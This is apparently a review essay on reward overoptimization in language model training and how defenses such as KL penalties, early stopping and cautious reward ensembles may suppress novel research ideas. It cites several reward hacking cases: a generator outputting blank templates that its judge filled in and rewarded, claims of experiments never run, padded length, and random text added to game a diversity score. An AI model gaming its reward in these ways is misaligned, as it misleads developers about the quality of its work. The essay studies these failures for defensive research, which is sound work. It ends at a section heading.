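# Measuring how much research novelty is lost to defenses against reward overoptimization

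## What is being traded, and what would count as measuring it?

Reward overoptimization happens when a developer trains an AI model to raise a score that only approximates what people want, and the score keeps rising after the outputs stop improving. Many defenses make the model more cautious. If the model was built to propose unusual research ideas, that caution may also suppress those ideas. To measure this tradeoff, an evaluation has to track both how much a defense reduces gaming of the score and how much it reduces originality.

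### An idea generator and its judge

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 14 billion parameters to propose methods for answering research questions taken from papers accepted at two machine learning conferences. A larger language model judged each idea using the question and the real paper's abstract, giving a reward of 1 if the idea matched the paper's method and 0 if not. The average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs (passes through the training data), then climbed steeply and was close to 1.0 by epoch 11.

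The generator had learned to output a template with the blank left in ("... your answer here ...") rather than better ideas. The judge, which had the abstract in its input, filled in the missing idea during its own reasoning, compared that idea with the abstract, found a good match and rewarded the output. Salimi and colleagues discovered this by reading samples that had earned full marks.

A blank template is easy to spot once someone looks, but other tricks are less obvious. While trying more than fifty versions of the judge's instructions, the same team also ran into ideas that were far too long, too vague to be wrong, or packed with specific detail irrelevant to the question. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and graded the plans against a checklist. The plans grew much longer, since a long plan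 touches on more items and language-model judges tend to favor length anyway. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *TIGER* that an idea generator may also earn a high reward for claiming experiments that nobody ran.

The remedy in *Debate as Reward* was a stricter judge. Two "analyst" copies of the judge model debate whether the idea matches the paper, and an "evaluator" copy decides. The team tested judges on 177 examples that seven experts had labeled. The original single judge had a precision of 0.85, so about 15 in every 100 ideas it rewarded did not deserve it. The panel raised precision to 1.00, but recall, the share of deserving ideas that get the reward, fell from 0.49 to 0.30. The panel therefore rejected seven in ten ideas that the experts would have accepted. Salimi and colleagues made that choice knowingly, arguing that a false reward does more harm in training than a missed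 one because training will push the model toward it.

That argument is probably right about hacking, but it doesn't settle the effect on originality, because "deserving" here means close to a paper that already exists. A sound proposal that answers the question by a route not considered in that paper earns zero, the same score the blank template gets under the repaired judge. The team concedes that its reward may favor proposals that resemble well-known literature.

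### Proxy reward, gold reward and two ways to optimize

A reward model, or judge, scores another model's outputs, and the scores are used to train that model or select among its outputs. Some reward models learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer; others are ordinary language models with written grading instructions. The proxy reward is the score being optimized. The gold reward is a more trusted score that is kept out of training and used to check whether the outputs really improved.

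Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built an experiment around this distinction. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimized against the proxies while tracking the gold model's score. Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy so hard that the gold reward levels off or falls. The underlying behavior is reward hacking, which means producing outputs that earn a high proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's flaws. The problem persists with better models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing, and the reward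 model's score rose continuously while results on outside benchmarks eventually declined.

One of the two common ways to optimize against a judge is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to research ideas using a round-robin tournament. The model proposes a group of ideas in response to one paper, a judge trained on citation counts compares every pair, and each idea's reward is its share of wins. Training then makes ideas with above-average rewards within the group more likely.

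Best-of-n selection samples n outputs, scores them and keeps the top one, without changing the model. It is also prone to reward hacking, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) traces to the "winner's curse" in auctions. The highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item most. Likewise, the top-scoring output out of a thousand tends to be one that the judge overrated.

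Either method moves the outputs away from those of the reference model, the model as it was before optimization. The usual measure of that drift is the KL divergence, in nats:

KL = average over the trained model's outputs y of log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model produces y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model does. If the reference model produces an idea once in a thousand tries and the trained model produces it every time, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats. For best-of-n, the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.2 nats for n = 8 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

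### The defenses

With a KL penalty, training maximizes the proxy reward minus β times that divergence, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The penalty depends only on how improbable an output was under the reference model, so a blank template and a brilliant idea receive the same penalty if they were equally improbable.

Early stopping ends training before the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup a KL penalty affected the gold reward in much the same way as early stopping. A related trick is to cap the reward that any output can earn. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests this trick among others.

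Cautious ensembles score each output with several reward models and combine the scores pessimistically. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes using either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. It notes that using the lowest score can hurt performance because it is so conservative. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) gets a similar effect from a single reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. Its stated aim is to keep the trained model away from outputs whose reward is uncertain, and unusual ideas tend to be among those outputs.

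*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) shows the conflict clearly. It trains a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses, so that a large prediction error marks an unfamiliar response. It then subtracts this error as a penalty for risk, whereas research on exploration has long added the same kind of error as a bonus for novelty. Yu, Wu and Block also criticize an earlier method, which keeps selection close to the original model, for rejecting responses that are better and only slightly unusual.

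Stricter or multiple judges are meant to catch what one judge lets through, as the debating panel was. The list of penalized habits can also grow during training. In Baldo and colleagues' system, a language model reads samples as training proceeds and writes new penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage.

A validity gate withholds reward from any output that fails a separate check. *ExTra* (2026) applies one to reasoning problems, giving a bonus for being different only to correct solutions. Research ideas have no answer key, so a gate for them has to rely on another judge or on running the experiment.

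Gu and colleagues use neutral rewriting, in which a fixed language model restates each idea without promotional wording or unsupported certainty before their reward model scores it. This should harm originality less than the other defenses, provided the rewriter keeps what is unusual about an idea, and they note that whether rewriting preserves content still needs to be examined. The language model whose preferences the system was imitating chose the full system's ideas over those from a version without rewriting in 45 of 76 comparisons, and over those from a version without the extra quality judge in 69 of 76. These preferences don't show whether the ideas became more or less original.

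### Three things people call originality

Novelty is how different an idea is from existing work. Diversity is how different a model's ideas are from one another. Distance from the reference model, measured by KL divergence, is how far the model's outputs have moved from what it produced before optimization. People use "originality" for all three, but a model's ideas can be high on one and low on another.

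Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, trained a model to write research proposals from the titles of funded grants. They rewarded one version only for the finished proposal, and another also for intermediate steps that opened new directions or contributed to the result. The extra reward made individual proposals more novel but made the collection less diverse. A language model compared the novelty of each proposal with that of a reconstruction of the funded project, using the closest published papers as reference, and the proposals' share of wins rose from 56.3 to 61.6 percent with the extra reward. The team also sorted proposals into seven types of research idea and computed the effective number of types in use, which falls when a few types dominate. That number dropped from about 6.6 to 6.0, and a parallel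 count for types of contribution dropped by about 0.4.

Distance from the reference model is an even looser measure of novelty. The generator that learned to output a blank template had moved far from its starting point, but its output was neither novel nor diverse. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while small, targeted changes can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL. KL divergence alone therefore does not prove that novelty has been lost or gained.

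A fabricated or incoherent proposal may well be unlike anything in the literature, so removing it would register as a loss on a raw novelty score. The quantity worth protecting is therefore valid novelty, the novelty of ideas that pass a separate soundness check.

### What a measurement needs

Suppose an experimenter trains the same idea generator many times, changing only the defense, and plots each run's hacking against its valid novelty. A run is dominated if another run has less hacking and at least as much novelty. The runs that are not dominated form the frontier, along which less hacking comes with less novelty. Experimenters already draw such curves for other pairs of goals. For example, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varies the KL coefficient and plots reward against KL divergence. Such a plot does not measure novelty, and KL divergence cannot stand in for it, for the reasons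 above.

Plotting novelty against reward hacking requires a defense whose strength can be varied, a measure of hacking that is independent of the training reward, a measure of novelty that is independent of both that reward and the hacking measure, and a baseline with no training.

The defense's strength has to vary because switching it on or off gives only two points and doesn't show what happens between them. Yu and colleagues shifted weight in steps from the reward model to their caution term and recorded accuracy on grade-school math problems when choosing among 512 answers. Accuracy rose from 71.2 percent with no caution to 81.0 percent at a caution weight of 0.8, then fell to 79.8 percent with caution alone. An on-off comparison would have missed that peak, and it would also miss whether novelty declines slowly at first and then quickly.

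The measure of hacking has to be independent of the training reward, because hacking corrupts that reward. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models against their own verdicts on math problems. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at 0.20. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55 percent of the errors, so using a second language model as the judge is weak evidence of independence. Goel and colleagues used 225 hours of expert evaluation, in which the experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70 percent of research goals.

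The novelty measure has to stay out of the reward for the same reason. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports that a model rewarded for correct answers and diversity learned to give the right answer followed by random text, which raised its diversity score. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) applies a novelty reward to research ideas, rewarding a model for ideas whose numerical representations lie far from those of retrieved papers. Once a model has been trained to increase that distance, the distance is poor evidence of whether novelty rose. The novelty measure also has to be separate from the hacking measure. If one judge supplies both scores, its bias against unfamiliar ideas can raise the hacking score and lower the novelty score together, and the plot will show a relationship that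 comes only from that bias.

Fu and colleagues compared trained models with the model before reinforcement learning, so a win rate of 50 percent meant no change. After undefended training, the length-adjusted win rate was 0.1 percent. One defense raised it to 47.6 percent, which is much better than undefended training but slightly worse than not training at all.

### The cost may be negative

Defended training may yield more novelty than undefended training, in which case the defense has not "lost" any. A model that has found a trick tends to repeat it, and a defense that stops the repetition can restore variety. In a hypothetical example, an untrained model produces 20 valid and novel ideas per hundred, undefended training cuts that to 8, and a defense brings it back to 15. The defense has added 7 ideas per hundred, even though the model still produces 5 fewer than it did before training.

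There is evidence for this from outside research ideation. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), a small KL penalty kept a coding model from collapsing into maximum-length output. The model scored 0.318 on a measure of response variety, compared with 0.005 for the run that collapsed. *GARDO* (2025) reports that image generators trained without a KL penalty scored well on the proxy reward but poorly on diversity and on quality measures not used in training.

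Selecting for novelty need not hurt the main objective either. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes an automated researcher that searched for ways to reduce sycophancy and power seeking in language models. When a filter let through only proposals that a judge rated surprising, the best method's score beat the unfiltered run on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking. Rated surprise also rose, partly because the filter selected for it, but the filter did not use the score.

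Heavy-handed defenses can do the reverse. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a training run with separate penalties for echoing, repetition, low diversity and suspicious patterns. Together, the penalties outweighed the positive rewards, and the model ended up copying simple text, which was its safest option despite the penalty for echoing. The developers had to cut the penalties by 60 to 75 percent.

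## What do curves of gold reward against KL divergence show?

Researchers have a well-tested way to measure the hacking side of the tradeoff. They optimize a model against a proxy reward and, at intervals, plot the gold reward of its outputs against its KL divergence from the reference model. Without a defense, gold reward usually rises at first, then falls as the model overoptimizes the proxy. By this measure, a defense works if it raises the peak gold reward or prevents the later decline.

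### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues drew the first systematic curves of this kind, using a gold reward model in place of people. Their proxy reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Reward scores have no natural zero, so they shifted each reward model's scores to make the average before optimization 0. A positive gold reward therefore means an improvement on the starting model.

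In an example from the paper's appendix, a proxy with 12 million parameters ranked answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about the swirling winds of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy (the best of 30,000 was a respectable answer about potholes), but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

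The team found a simple formula for each way of optimizing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which behaves more like a distance than KL itself does. For best-of-n selection, the gold reward R is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Experimenters fit the constants α and β to data for each proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain.

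Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to different kinds of error. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both the gold score and the noise following a bell curve, the winner's curse would make gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward but never fall. They attribute most of the actual fall in gold reward to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers were better will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Original ideas are also unlike the training data, so hacking sets in where the proxy is least able to recognize a good new idea.

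### Where the peak is and what stopping early costs

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β·exp(α/β − 1).

With invented best-of-n values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at d = 2.5. The number of samples at that peak can be calculated from the standard formula for best-of-n KL.

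| d | KL (nats) | Samples (n) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 1.84 | 16 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | about 25 | 1.05 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.80 |

Stopping at d = 1.5 gives up 0.20, or 16 percent of the best available gold reward, but needs only 25 samples instead of 1,400. Continuing to d = 4 loses 0.45, more than a third. A developer who can't see the gold reward would be wise to stop early here, because the proxy reward doesn't show when the gold reward has peaked.

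Early stopping loses more gold reward when the proxy is good. If β were 0.1, the peak would move to d = 5 with a gold reward of 2.5, and a developer who still stopped at d = 1.5 would get 1.28, about half of what was available. In the real experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxies grew larger, so a stopping point chosen for a weak proxy gives up much of the gold reward available from a strong one.

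The constants don't carry over between methods. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = 55, or nearly 3,000 nats, while the best-of-n formula peaks at 6.25 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the usual formula for KL divergence under best-of-n sampling is only an upper bound, although most of this literature treats it as exact. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice among its n samples. It overstates the divergence for a model that can only answer yes or no, with equal probability. Selecting the preferred answer can move that model by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and keeps growing with n. Full research proposals rarely repeat word for word, so the formula should work for them, but it would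 overstate the divergence for a generator that already repeats itself.

### How well the formulas held up

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. It then predicted the result when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10 nats. They also compared two sizes of the model being optimized, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. In their setup, the KL at which gold reward peaked depended much more on the judge than on the model being optimized.

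The reinforcement learning formula is less secure. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right, but Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fit or extrapolated worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later tested it on three methods that skip the separate reward model and adjust a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The tests covered three model sizes and seven penalty strengths, with GPT-4's judgments of summaries as the gold measure. The hump appeared again, and under loose penalties the models did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The formula from Gao and colleagues fit these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n formula, did about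 as well, so the hump is a more robust finding than the exact formula for it.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs. Their finding that a penalty acts like early stopping comes from one experiment in which they varied it. Runs with different penalties all followed the same curve of gold reward against KL, and a stronger penalty made the run settle at a lower KL. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, because it raised the proxy reward at a given KL without measurably improving the gold reward. In terms of the table, a penalty could make a run settle at d = 2.5 instead of d = 4, but it couldn't raise the peak gold reward above 1.25.

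They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that experimenters choose by hand, and they mostly kept the defaults. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how far each update can move the model. That limit seemed to reduce overoptimization more than an explicit KL penalty did, and they don't know why. If the KL penalty result holds elsewhere, KL penalties and early stopping are equally good for gold reward, so a developer would choose between them based on other effects, such as how each affects variety.

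A KL penalty can also fail outright. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) models the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but not vanishingly so, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward even after the penalty while its true utility barely changes. Suppose a model devotes 1 percent of its outputs to something the reference model would produce once in a billion tries. This adds only about 0.15 nats of KL divergence, but if the proxy overrates that output by 1,000 points, the average proxy reward rises by 10. The paper also shows that when the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, optimization under a KL penalty does raise true utility. Measuring KL divergence is not enough to tell which case applies.

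### Cautious ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the experiment with public models to test a different defense. The model being optimized had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model had 7 billion, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75 percent of the time, the team made one condition more realistic by giving 25 percent of the training comparisons the wrong label.

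Their ensembles usually had five proxies, which differed only in the random seed for training. If R₁ to R_k are the scores that the k proxies give an output, the team compared three ways to combine them:

- Mean: (R₁ + … + R_k)/k
- Worst case: the lowest of R₁, …, R_k
- Uncertainty-weighted: the mean minus λ times the variance of the k scores

The constant λ sets how much disagreement among the proxies lowers an idea's uncertainty-weighted score. Suppose all five proxies give a conventional idea a 3, and they give an unusual idea 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7. The unusual idea has the higher mean, 4 against 3, but its lowest score is 1, so it loses under the worst-case rule. Its variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 its uncertainty-weighted score is 2, below the conventional idea's 3, while with λ = 0.1 it is 3.6 and the unusual idea wins. These results are the same whether the unusual idea exploits errors in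 some of the proxies or is a good idea that only some of them score accurately.

With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious rule showed any overoptimization on gold reward, with or without label noise. The plain mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy. Final gold reward was higher than with the average single proxy, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones.

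Under PPO, the cautious ensemble rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped it without a notable loss of gold reward. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. A weak penalty with an ensemble therefore did better than a strong penalty alone, which complicates the earlier finding that a penalty merely stops training early.

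Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the proxy reward models disagreed during PPO training with noisy labels. Optimizing the mean of their scores increased the variance between them about 2.5 times, whereas uncertainty weighting held the increase to about 20 percent. With uncertainty weighting, the policy stayed among outputs on which the reward models agreed. The team did not measure whether this also made the outputs less original.

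### Errors that every judge shares

An ensemble can only catch an error that some of its members avoid. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because all the members may make similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training, like the proxies of Coste and colleagues.

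Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared error matters. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their mean score is

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

With five judges and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.6σ², about what 1.7 independent judges would achieve. Adding more judges can't reduce it below 0.5σ². The judges share the remaining error, so it doesn't make them disagree. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores can't reveal such an error, so checking for it requires evidence from outside those scores.

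They show that random noise in the gold score looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges, so an experimenter with one noisy gold measure may blame the ensemble for the gold measure's faults. They propose adding a second gold measure whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. Ideally, the two measures would be of different kinds, such as an exact test and a judge.

Experiments support this worry. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on grade-school math problems against several evaluators improved at first, but its accuracy later fell while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising. Much the same happened with a single evaluator.

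Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, got mixed results from the uncertainty-weighted rule. It did better than undefended training in both of their settings for following general instructions, but worse in all four settings for summarizing online posts. In one of those four, it won 6.1 percent of comparisons with human-written summaries, while undefended training won 21.0 percent. Their ensembles had three members, each smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size comparable. This may have weakened the method's results, although larger members did not help with the smallest model on the summarizing task. The near-complete success that Coste and colleagues reported doesn't seem to extend to every task.

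### How much drift the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. They did notice that below a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing law. They treat the gold rewards of possible responses as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let K be the KL budget, M the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the gain in gold reward can't exceed

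σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

While K is the smaller term, the gain can grow with √K, which is d, matching the early climb that Gao and colleagues saw. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further drift can't raise the maximum gain and only adds to the risk of overoptimization. The KL budget should therefore grow slowly, with the logarithm of the amount of data. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by only 40 percent.

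To test this, the team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak across data sizes, log M explained 99.0 percent, and M explained 57.1 percent. The experiment shows that returns to data diminish sharply, but the results for that proxy barely distinguish √(log M) from log M.

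The law is discouraging for judges of research ideas, which usually learn from few expert comparisons. If a judge has 1,000 comparisons and a tenth of possible responses are relevant to any one research question, the second term is 5.3 nats, about as much drift as choosing the best of 550 samples. This is a rough figure from a stylized model. Aouad and colleagues tested the law only by selecting and reweighting sampled responses, leaving trained models and human preferences to future work.

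### Defenses that change the curve

If a KL penalty only moves a run along a fixed curve, a better defense would have to change the curve, and two newer methods appear to do so.

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), Xu, Kang and colleagues built caution into the reward model. Their method repeatedly samples a batch of responses, finds the one the reward model scores highest, and trains the reward model to score that response lower relative to ordinary ones. The reward model must also keep predicting the original human preferences, which prevents it from lowering every score. They then trained models with one billion parameters to summarize posts, and another language model compared the results with human-written summaries.

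With an ordinary reward model, removing the KL penalty raised the trained model's KL divergence from 9.2 to 192.6 nats and cut its win rate from 40.2 to 7.2 percent. With the pessimistic reward model, removing the penalty raised the divergence from 11.6 to 114.0 nats and the win rate from 36.0 to 40.8 percent. That is hardly better than the 40.2 percent from an ordinary reward model with a penalty. The new finding is a model that was still good at 114 nats, which a KL penalty would have ruled out. A large KL divergence is therefore not in itself a sign of hacking.

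Ono and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and adjust how training uses its scores. Training encourages outputs that score above their group's average and discourages those that score below it. Their method estimates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move an output's score across that average. Outputs that would cross easily get less weight, and those that would cross most easily can push training in the opposite direction. In the summarizing setting where undefended training reached a 21.0 percent win rate, this method reached 60.0 percent.

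They also compared the new method with the peak of undefended training, as Gao and colleagues' result calls for. On summaries, undefended training reached its best gold reward at around 100 nats and then declined. Even that peak was lower than the new method's gold reward at the end of training. In one setting, however, the new method reached 66.0 percent, slightly below undefended training at 66.9 and well below a rival defense at 78.3. It also did not replace the KL penalty, since gold reward collapsed with or without the method when the penalty was very small. The team used the gold model's win rate to choose the settings for every method, so the gold score was not entirely held out.

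### What the axes leave out

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. They found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, and its KL grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last, and KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, best-of-n ended at about 8.4 nats, while some PPO runs passed 150. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked higher. Comparing defenses involves the same difficulty, because it is hard to tell which runs have had equal amounts of optimization.

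Even within one method, a model that moves farther in KL divergence can exploit the proxy less. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a small example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, one of which the proxy wrongly scores as 1. A model that shifts to producing the overrated output 40 percent of the time has moved only 0.013 nats, and its average proxy reward is 0.40. A model that shifts toward one of the other outputs has moved 0.280 nats, more than 20 times as far, but its average proxy reward is 0.15.

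KL divergence limits how much worse the proxy's error can get. If proxy and gold rewards both lie between 0 and 1, Wahi's bound limits the change in the average gap between them to 2√(KL/2). But the gap can't change by more than 2 in any case, so the bound is no use from 2 nats onward, a level that choosing the best of 20 samples already reaches.

The blank template showed that a model can move far without becoming original. An original model and a dull one can also end up at the same distance from the reference model. Suppose a reference model proposes 100 different ideas equally often. If one developer trains it to always propose the most familiar idea, and another trains it to always propose the only unpublished one, both models have moved log 100, or 4.6 nats. Hacking can even make a model more ordinary. In another of Wahi's examples, the proxy most overrates an output that the base model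 already produces half the time. Selecting by that proxy lowers true reward from the start, and the model can end up producing only that output without moving more than 0.69 nats.

Gold reward doesn't measure novelty. On the riddle, the gold model gave the sponge 0.48 and the pothole 0.55, but those scores don't show which is the stock answer. The model had learned what people prefer, and people can prefer an answer whether or not they have heard it before.

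## Do defenses narrow or preserve the range of outputs?

A KL penalty keeps a model's good ideas in roughly the proportions in which the reference model produced them. If the reference model produced many good ideas at similar rates, the penalty preserves that variety, which training without a penalty tends to destroy. If it rarely produced the best ideas, they stay rare unless the judge scores them well above the common ones. Cautious ensembles can reject an unusual idea because their judges' scores for it differ.

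### How much extra reward a rare idea needs

Training with a KL penalty of weight β has a known best solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If training fully succeeds, it multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the formula by setting the slope of the penalized objective, which has a single peak, to zero.

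Z cancels in a comparison of two outputs. A rare idea therefore ends up as likely as a common one when

r(rare) − r(common) = β × log(p_common / p_rare)

where p_common and p_rare are the reference model's probabilities for the two ideas. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 conference, derive this condition and build much of their argument on it.

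| Original odds against the rare idea | Extra reward needed at β = 0.05 | Extra reward needed at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 0.12 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.35 | 3.45 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.69 | 6.91 |

The size of these amounts depends on the judge's scale. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an extra 3.45 is impossible, and at β = 0.5 even a score of 1 against a score of 0 could only make up for odds of about 7 to 1. On a ten-point scale, the same β would be much less restrictive. The calculation also works for ideas if the judge gives every wording of an idea the same reward and the probabilities of all its wordings are added together.

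A smaller β favors ideas that are rarer but score higher. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one good answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and a rarer one had a reward of 1.0 and a log probability of −5.95. By the formula, the rarer answer should become more likely than the other once β drops below 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

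Lowering β also gives the judge's mistakes more influence. When β is very small, the top-scoring idea gets nearly all the probability. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, two equally common ideas whose rewards differ by 0.1 have odds of more than 10^43 to 1. To keep the odds within 10 to 1 at that setting, the rewards would have to be within 0.0023 of each other, and that precision would be hard for any judge of research ideas to achieve.

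### Why training without a penalty loses variety

One argument for the penalty is that training without it can eliminate good outputs. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) analyze a simple model in which several choices earn a reward of 1 and one bad choice earns 0. They prove that if training has no penalty and takes small enough steps, two standard algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO, eventually put all the probability on a single good choice, even though the other good choices earn the same reward.

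Suppose a model produces good idea A 30 percent of the time, good idea B 10 percent of the time and worthless ideas otherwise. Under REINFORCE, the average update toward a good idea is proportional to how often the model already produces it, so the update toward A is three times as large as the update toward B, and the gap between them widens. Once the worthless ideas are gone, the average update is zero, but chance keeps changing the probabilities. If an idea's probability falls close to zero, the model hardly ever produces it again, so reward can't raise its probability back up.

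Dang and colleagues show that REINFORCE with a KL penalty ends up keeping the good choices in their original proportions. If A and B have equal rewards, A would stay three times as common, as the formula above implies. The penalty therefore preserves variety among good ideas but can't increase it.

This is a reason to prefer a penalty to early stopping, although Gao and colleagues found that the two had about the same effect on gold reward. In the simple model, an unpenalized run drifts toward the more common idea from the first step, so stopping early limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. Dang and colleagues found a related tradeoff in language models that learned math from worked solutions. Earlier versions of a model gave more varied answers but were less accurate on a single try. Averaging the parameters of an early and a late version produced a model that was more accurate on a single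 try than the late version and more likely than the early version to get at least one right answer in many tries.

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty on a task with many correct answers. They trained a very small language model to find paths through a network of 100 points, with a reward of 1 for any valid path, and counted the distinct correct paths it found in 100 tries at the same problem. Without a penalty, the model reached and maintained 100 percent accuracy on its training problems, but the number of distinct paths gradually fell to one per problem. Accuracy on new problems then fell as training continued. They also prove that once training accuracy is perfect, each further step on average brings the model no closer to an even spread over the valid moves, and generally takes it farther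 away.

With a KL penalty, the model still found many paths at the end of training, but its training accuracy was lower. A heavier penalty led to more variety and less accuracy. Wang and colleagues explain both effects the same way. If the reference model seldom makes a valid move, the penalty keeps that move from disappearing but also from becoming common. They suggest this is why other researchers disagree about KL penalties, which help when the starting model is capable and hinder training when it is weak.

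The loss in accuracy may come from the algorithm rather than the task. Wang and colleagues tested a different algorithm, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible move. When they rewarded individual moves as well as arrival at the target, Q-learning matched the unpenalized model's training accuracy while keeping its answers varied.

### Why a penalized model can still collapse

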